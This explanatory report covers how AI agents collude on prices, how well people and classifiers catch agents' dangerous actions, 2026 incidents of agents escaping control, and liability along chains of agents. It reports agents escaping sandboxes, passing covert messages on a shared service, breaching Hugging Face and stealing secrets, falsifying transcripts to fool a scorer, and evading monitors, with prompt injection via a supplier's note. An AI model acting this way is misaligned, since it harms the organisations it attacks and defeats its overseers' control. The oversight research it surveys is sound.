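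Language models could keep prices high even there if they saw the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and chose a new price every round. Two agents moved toward competitive prices if they instead saw a summary of their results and only periodically set the probability of charging each price. Bichler and colleagues also paired agents that had different set-ups. In some of these markets, one agent set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, but both prices could stay above cost. Mixing agents therefore doesn't reliably restore competition, and an inspector who examines only the model and its instructions could miss what keeps prices high.

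### Who can step in

The housing company can rewrite its own agents' instructions, but not those of a supplier's agents. Reid and colleagues classify groups of agents by how much governance they share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can stop them all. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared setting, such as an online marketplace, and accept its rules. In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

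This is a guide to who could act, not an estimate of how often agents will fail. It is useful because the same fault may need a different remedy in each setting. If the company's own agents send two plumbers to one flat, its engineers can give the agents a shared calendar. If sellers' agents keep prices high on a marketplace, no single seller can fix the problem, but the marketplace could limit what the agents see of each other's prices.

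Such a limit can also have drawbacks. Germany requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, which helps drivers find cheap fuel but also lets pricing software track every competitor's prices. Public authorities could change that rule, but there may be no comparable rule for agents that deal with each other across the open internet, and no single body with the power to change one.

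## Do people who supervise agents catch their mistakes?

A reviewer who has time to look at every action can still approve a harmful one. An agent at the housing company might ask to delete a folder of old photographs, and the reviewer might approve without noticing that the folder also holds this year's tenancy agreements. Research on automation, much of it older than AI agents, offers several reasons why people miss such mistakes.

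Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests and to check less for oneself. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice even though other evidence contradicts it. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Studies have found that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

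Attention also fades when there is rarely anything to find. A reviewer who has approved 300 harmless requests expects the next one to be harmless, and she is usually right. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for the same coding agent, one that requires a person's approval five times and one that requires it hundreds of times. The extra requests may not make the second guard safer, because a dangerous request late in the series reaches someone who is tired and used to clicking "approve".

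People can also lose, or never develop, the skill they need to recognise a mistake. A clerk who has sorted repair requests for ten years knows that a damp patch above a fuse box is urgent, but someone who has only approved an agent's sorting may never learn this.

### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines these problems into a single argument. It starts from what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Agents are useful because they need little direction, so their users have less to do and lose track of what is going on. Yet users still have to judge a fast stream of plans, commands and results, often while doing their own work, so they take shortcuts, such as trusting a summary because it is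 well written. Mitchell and colleagues say that "oversight degrades the overseer" because, over time, users get less practice at the critical thinking that supervision requires.

They also describe a feedback loop that could arise without any developer intending it. Developers often train models on people's ratings and evaluate agents partly by how often users approve their actions. If tired users approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce more of that output, and users will find it even easier to approve without thinking.

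One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a running plan. Others expect better explanations to solve the problem, but users rarely study explanations closely, and the explanations can be wrong. A third objection is that well-aligned agents will not need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such alignment yet, and that training on the ratings of inattentive people could make agents worse.

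The argument is more convincing about attention than about lasting damage to skills. Much of its evidence for skill loss comes from other uses of AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. No study seems to have followed the same people through months of supervising agents and measured whether they catch fewer mistakes at the end.

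### Laws that rely on a human overseer

Many governments already require a person to oversee automated decisions. Green examined 41 laws, bills and policy documents on government algorithms and found three approaches: restricting decisions made "solely" by a machine, requiring that officials be free to override the machine, and requiring "meaningful" human involvement.

He finds problems with all three. An agency can get around the restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having an official rubber-stamp them. Letting people override the algorithm does not help if they override the wrong decisions. US judges, for instance, frequently reject an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Policymakers hope to make human involvement meaningful partly by explaining the algorithm's output,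 but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

Staff who screened child-welfare cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. But Green concludes that most research shows people can't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, so rules requiring human checks create a false sense of security. Officials adopt an algorithm they would not trust alone because a person will check it. The rules also shift blame to that person.

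Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. By that standard, the housing company would have to find out how many mistakes its reviewer catches before relying on her.

Most of the algorithms in Green's survey produce a score or a recommendation about one person at a time. Someone reviewing an agent's work may see dozens of technical requests in an afternoon, so Green's findings might not apply to agents.

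### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The largest direct test comes from Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code used to ask users for approval before running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default to "auto mode", in which an AI model called a classifier decides which actions to allow and which to block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

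Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked 6 commands that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

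| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

The people were an even weaker backup to the classifier than their overall catch rate suggests. They caught 15% of the commands it caught, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their successes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the missed commands. The two checks tended to fail together, as copies of one model do, presumably because some commands were harder for both to recognise.

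Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

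### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the company benefits if customers leave its agent running longer. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. A developer protecting her employer's customer database might well check commands more carefully.

The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* helps to rule this out, reporting that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff. But it also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. These cases are harder to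 judge than clearly dangerous commands because they depend on what the user agreed to. Someone who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic backs up the experiment with data from real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because the two groups of users may have differed in other ways and an AI model graded the harm.

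### What independent studies found

No outside team appears to have repeated Anthropic's comparison. The nearest equivalent is an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), where 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them malicious.

Many of the malicious requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and ask permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so only someone who knows what the agent did earlier would notice a problem.

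The volunteers used one of four interfaces, 20 people to each. The share of requests they approved depended on how much they could see:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
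| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Still, the overall pattern suggests that people who can see what an action will do miss fewer dangers, but take longer and refuse a few more safe requests.

Even with the short description, these volunteers blocked 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the higher rate is that there were only 12 requests and half were malicious, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit could become the main risk when violations are rare.

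Real prompts often give people very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear, as when an agent asks to run a setup script without showing what the script does. A few reports involved both. The sample includes only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often prompts prevented harm.

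Diligent people can miss problems too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's work but never obtained the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. *Are You Sure?* (2026) found that many of its 303 participants were susceptible to deception by a compromised agent.

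Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful, since 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear of more problems and approve more.

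The survey relies on developers' self-reports, and none of these studies confirms the 13.6% figure. But they make it hard to dismiss Anthropic's result as an artefact of one company's test.

### What people do in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of individual prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who blocks every dangerous command will have an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than one who blocks none.

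Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that in practice lets the agent run almost any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. These users may have decided that the prompts are not worth their time. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to get work done rather than growing trust. A system that learned from past approvals which actions to allow could therefore allow actions that users had approved only because they were tired.

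Experienced users of Claude Code are more likely to let it run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it 750 times. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, a turn being the work Claude does before it stops, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

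The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubles, from five turns in a hundred to nine, but that still leaves 91 without an interruption. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more input. The rise is evidence against the idea that people simply become passive, but it doesn't show that they catch more mistakes.

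### Do people supervise plans better than single actions?

Users reject only 3% of Claude Code's individual prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. People may supervise well when they are asked about something they can judge. A plan is short and comes before the work starts, and the user mainly needs to know what she wants in order to judge it. The homeowner may not understand a command that edits her calendar, but she will notice if the agent plans to replace her boiler instead of repairing it.

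People should also stay more alert when an agent asks for approval less often. Suppose an agent asks 200 times a day, and its user blocks 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If dangerous commands are spread evenly across the prompts, she blocks 8% of them overall. If the agent asks only 20 times and those prompts include every dangerous command, she blocks 17%. But if half the dangerous commands run without a prompt, she blocks only 8.5% of all dangerous commands, barely more than she did with 200 prompts.

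The weakness of this reading is that users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't always mean they caught a mistake. We also can't tell from a 39% rejection rate how many of the other 61% of plans were dangerous. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its experiment, and settling this question would take a similar experiment with dangerous plans.

A sound plan can also go wrong when the agent carries it out. Mitchell and colleagues say that developers overseeing coding agents treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. They base this on the interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) with 17 participants, 12 of them from one company. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice scenario, a plan to send the auditor the totals would have deserved approval, because the problem arose only after the agent read the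 supplier's note.

### Trusting the classifier instead

The other reading is that machines are taking over the oversight and people now have to trust them. This is happening for individual commands. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode by default, and in October the company announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps.

Trusting the classifier may be reasonable, since it did much better than the testers. Hossain and colleagues' tests of a different automated monitor offer some independent support. When the monitor could block actions, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 malicious runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. But the monitor did worse against attacks designed to get around it. Its detection rate for violations that built up over several steps fell from 86%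 to 75%, and to 64% when it could see only part of what the agent did.

A user who relies on a classifier still needs a way to know when it fails. Anthropic makes both Claude and the classifier that checks it, and in the earlier post the classifier was also a Claude model, so the two could miss the same problems. Anthropic tries to reduce one such risk by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier, so that the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision.

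People can also supervise the classifier by testing it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and showed Anthropic some that the classifier missed. After Anthropic made changes, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Testers can spend days on an attack without holding up anyone's work. Testing gives the public a form of control only if outsiders can run the tests and someone has the authority to act on the results.

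Auto mode still returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is another example of Bainbridge's irony, because users get less practice but still have to make some of the hardest decisions.

To keep such reviewers capable, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that companies could have them record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, regularly do some of the work without AI, and take turns so that nobody reviews for too long. Companies could also routinely plant known errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, to check whether reviewers still notice them. Demand for these measures may be low, because early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

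## Have AI agents already acted beyond their operators' control?

Several times in 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had authorised them to enter. In the best-documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. People stopped the agents in every known case, but OpenAI had reason to act weeks before it did.

### The Hugging Face breach

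OpenAI published its account in August 2026. The trouble began during training in May and got worse in June, when agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its customers' agents have, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what they can reach, but many of them shared a service that supplied them with software. They used it to leave each other messages and to escape the sandboxes.

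| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file; others found it and added their own notes | No known response |
| 26 May | Got onto the internet against the rules | Around this date, an OpenAI team saw some of the messages and some of the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the shared service | An alert led staff to the message board, but on-call responders advised that the test did not have to stop |
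| 4–7 July | Used the service so heavily that it crashed | Staff found the intrusion, took the service offline, closed the gaps they knew of and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | — | Hugging Face announced the breach; OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
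| 19–20 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own systems | After a new alert, OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own programs on dozens of servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

### Where the time went

The correction time was 54 days, counted from the forbidden internet access on 26 May. A team at OpenAI saw some of the traffic at about the time it began, so noticing it took up little of that time. Stopping the tests was also fairly quick, as responders began shutting them down within about five and a half hours of the alert on 19 July.

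Almost all of the delay came after some people had seen the warning signs but before anyone decided to stop. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI therefore had technical control without institutional control, like the housing company whose engineer can shut the agent down but never sees the complaints.

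The clearest chance to act came on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, when responders knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and other episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

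Stopping that one test might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out came from tests that started in July. OpenAI would also have had to ask why its agents kept trying to get out. Instead, staff repaired the service, and agents reached the internet again the day after testing resumed.

Speed mattered more once the attack was under way. The agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. On 19 July, between the alert and the first shutdowns, they read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets at OpenAI.

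Hugging Face had no control over the agents, but it shut them out of its systems six days before OpenAI stopped them. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### What the agents were trying to do

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning.

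OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but went along with it to help the other agents.

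Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents behind the attack were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR later came to a different conclusion. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must use a specified flaw to retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved that way, but within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, so they had little need for stolen answers.

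But the agents expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, and they wanted to get past that check. METR found that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

The agents also helped each other in ways that concern for their own scores would not explain. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Hammond and colleagues' list of risk factors includes goals and abilities that only a group has. This is a clear example, because METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of these results alone.

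### How reliable these accounts are

People detect misbehaviour partly by reading records of what agents did, and the agents tried to falsify those records. METR found altered outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the cases it found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR used transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

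METR's investigation had other limits. OpenAI set the period it covered, agreed the seven questions with METR beforehand and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the removals did not hide anything important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models because many transcripts were too long for people to read in six days. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and the same model powered about 5% of the attacking agents. METR warns that its AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about.

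These problems affect the finding about motive more than the counts, which rest largely on saved messages. METR also did not examine how OpenAI's staff responded, so the only evidence about who knew what in May and June comes from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's fixes address the causes, work that could take weeks or months.

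### Other cases in 2026

A long delay before outsiders find out can be a problem in itself. Even if an agent has long since stopped, the people affected cannot check their records or challenge what it did until someone tells them. In the Medicare case, the unauthorised access to a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme happened on 18 June, but the government learned of it only on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI, by contrast, informed Hugging Face on the day it found the connection.

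Anthropic has disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained access to real organisations, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. TechRadar also reports that in some of the year's incidents, configuration errors left internet access open although the models had been told they were in a simulation. An agent that attacks a real company because it was told the target was simulated is not clearly misaligned. The company still suffers an intrusion, but the remedy in such a case is to fix the test.

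The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found that agents took unsanctioned actions in some of 122 test runs. METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving agents from companies other than OpenAI.

In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Some of these may turn out to be trivial, so the figure cannot be read as a count of break-ins.

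In one of the newest cases, on 20 October, about 40 agents in an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs a mathematics test for AI models. Some looked for administrators' passwords and posed as staff. Trajectory Labs had asked the agents for the official answers to problems that did not exist and had repeatedly told them never to give up, but it had not told them to attack anything. These details come from andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian report that relays the security news site BleepingComputer.

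When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents noticed the switch and went back to the real one. Epoch AI also set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff, and it received 487 messages in three hours. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not independently confirm this.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist hidden instructions planted by attackers.

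People sometimes blame AI for failures that have other causes. In November, technical disruptions hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator, and the homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be behind them. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators and the companies found more ordinary causes, including a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

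### Misaligned agents or poor security?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributes the Hugging Face breach to a combination of a misaligned goal, capable agents and a permissive environment. It treats neglected basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. It worries more that current training methods can give agents goals nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done.

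The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, also explains why better AI would not solve this. Making a system more competent helps when it fails because it lacks knowledge or skill, but makes the failure worse when it is working competently toward the wrong goal.

OpenAI's review of its own training supports the panel's concern. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents increasingly cheated and tried to probe systems they were not supposed to touch during training that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The agents had therefore been learning to behave this way before July.

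Security specialists tend to emphasise the environment in which the agents ran. The TechRadar article, by a manager at the security company Forescout, argues that the breach was not solely a failure of AI, because the technology around the agents enforced a different boundary from the one in their instructions. This fairly describes what happened at OpenAI, where agents in supposedly separate tests had the same login for a shared service. The UN brief likewise found failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring and response.

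The test conditions also made misbehaviour more likely. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks, 22% of its 898, that no model has ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be unusually persistent and let some agents work on a problem for much longer than its products allow. The Trajectory Labs experiment likewise combined an impossible task with pressure to keep going.

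OpenAI argues that its customers' agents are much safer. In preliminary experiments after the breach, adding the instructions and software that it uses in its products made agents less than a hundredth as likely to attack systems outside their task. However, OpenAI ran the experiments itself, on the test that had just gone wrong. Even at a hundredth of the previous rate, there would be as many attacks as before if a hundred times as many agents were running.

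Better isolation would probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach, whatever the agents were trying to do. Isolation helps less with agents in ordinary use, because many of them are useful only if they can reach the outside world. The homeowner's agent, for example, needs her email and bank card. Its task may also be impossible, if no engineer in town will repair the boiler for under £200, and then it matters a lot whether the agent gives up or looks for another way. So the security explanation accounts for how the agents got out of their tests, but the panel's concern about goals matters more for agents that people deliberately give access to the outside world.

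### How much control did people lose?

According to the Hindustan Times, the computer scientist Stuart Russell sees the Hugging Face breach as one of several "significant loss of control events". He says OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. The case only partly fits the UN panel's definition. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents, and its attempt in early July worked for only a day or two. But it stopped the tests within about a day of deciding to do so.

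None of the cases was a lasting loss of control, and people stopped all the activity they knew about. But finding every copy of a model can take time. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack. On 29 July, they found and shut down another version.

The breach was also an easier test of people's ability to stop AI agents than it might have been. METR found that many of the attacking agents, including all the coordinators it had identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July, for reasons it could not determine, so the attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off access the next day. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

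OpenAI was able to stop its agents, but it was slow to recognise the problem, and stopping them did not undo everything they had done. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords, but it could not be sure of erasing every copy of its private code.

These cases are poor evidence for how likely a worse one is or when it might happen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He was forecasting what future models could do, not reporting a finding from the breach. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

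## Who answers for harm done by an agent?

About a week after Hugging Face shut out the agents that had attacked it, it learned from OpenAI whose they were. People harmed by agents in ordinary use may find it harder to learn who is responsible, because several companies may have contributed to what the agent did and each can blame another.

### One cancelled repair

Suppose the housing company rents an agent from a software firm. In January a clerk asks the agent to clear out-of-date repair requests off the list by Friday. The agent starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, and tells it to close any requests from empty flats. The sub-agent looks up which flats are empty in a database run by a data company. Its data is two months old. A tenant moved into one of the flats in December, but the database still lists it as empty, so the sub-agent cancels his boiler repair. He spends nine nights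 without heating and ends up in hospital.

| Link in the chain | Who knew what | Who could have prevented it | Who can be made to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The clerk knew that some requests were old, but not how the agent would pick them | She could have checked the cancellations | Probably not the clerk, since employers usually answer for their staff's mistakes |
| Deploying firm | The housing company knew the flat had a tenant, because it collects his rent | It could have required approval for cancellations | The housing company, as his landlord |
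| Agent | The agent had the clerk's instruction, which did not mention empty flats | The software firm could have made it warn tenants before closing a request | Perhaps the software firm, if its product was defective |
| Sub-agent | The sub-agent had only the database's answer | The software firm could have made it check the rent records too | Nobody separately; the sub-agent has no money and stopped running that afternoon |
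| Outside tool | The data company knew its records were two months old | It could have shown the date of each record | Perhaps the data company, but it has no contract with the tenant |

The tenant can probably get compensation from his landlord, but it is much harder to say who was at fault. The clerk gave a sensible instruction, the company bought a product that usually works, and the data company never promised that its records were current. Any of them could have prevented the harm, but none had all the facts needed to foresee it.

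### How blame gets lost

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He still wanted to judge each official by what she had contributed and whether she had acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

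In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing and described three further barriers to accountability. People treat software bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. All three could come up in the tenant's case. For instance, the software firm's contract might exclude liability for wrong data.

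Gardhouse and colleagues find the many-hands problem in the European Union's AI Act, which divides duties among the company that makes a model, the company that builds a system on it and the organisation that uses the system. Each of the three depends on what the others disclose, and the gaps in their knowledge are larger when the system is an agent. Most of the Act's duties apply to systems in its high-risk category, and many agents fall outside it. The EU has delayed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

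If the landlord were a city council, there would be a further difficulty, because accountability in government requires a specific public actor who can answer for what was done, according to Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*. Researchers disagree about whether that should be the official who relied on the system or the agency that deployed it, and some would hold the vendor responsible.

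Andreas Matthias, another philosopher, argued in 2004 that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control to deserve the blame.

With many hands, several people each carry part of the responsibility, whereas in Matthias's gap there may be no one responsible. The cancelled repair is a case of many hands, since an investigator could trace every mistake to a person or a company. The homeowner's agent that makes up a newborn baby to get an earlier visit is a better candidate for Matthias's gap, because she never asked it to lie and its developer may have tried to train it not to.

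The nearest human operator can also be blamed for a failure she had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that companies could put human experts into chains of agents "merely to absorb liability".

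The clerk is the obvious person to blame, especially if the company had asked her to approve 400 cancellations on a Friday afternoon. Her name would be on the approval, although people who review many such requests in a row miss most of the dangerous ones. The company could then discipline her without changing the agent's permissions.

### Liability along a chain of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero at Google DeepMind propose rules for agents that hire other agents. If A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C. B has to answer to A for the whole job, including C's mistakes, and can then claim compensation from C. Building contractors have long worked this way with subcontractors. In the tenant's case, the housing company would claim from the software firm, which would claim from the data company.

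Responsibility becomes harder to assign as the chain of agents grows. Tomašev and colleagues say that a long chain may produce an "accountability vacuum", because nobody can reasonably expect a user to audit a sub-agent several steps away. They also borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate follows without question. For an AI agent, safety training and standing instructions determine this range. An order to close requests from empty flats breaks no rule, so every agent in the chain would carry it out, even though the clerk never mentioned empty flats.

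Their remedy is a "liability firebreak". At set points in the chain, an agent must either stop and ask its principal for new authority or accept full liability for everything further down. In practice, the firm behind the agent would bear that liability. A software firm that had to pay for the database's errors would have reason to choose a better database. Asking the principal is the weaker option because it recreates the problem of the clerk and her 400 approvals.

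### Whose agent was it?

All of this assumes that the victim can find out which agent acted and who was behind it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man in 2030 who lets Claude speed up his home internet. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI comes to his home because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. A version of Claude appears in the records, but nobody admits to running it, and the open-source agents no longer exist. It is also unclear how many agents took part, since the original Claude and its copies could count as one agent or as 18.

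Arbel and colleagues distinguish two legal problems. The first, thin identity, is connecting an agent's action to the person it acts for, much as banks must establish who their customers are. People who run agents have a reason to make this difficult, because they could be sued for what their agents do. The second, thick identity, is telling agents apart, so that the law can penalise the one that caused the harm.

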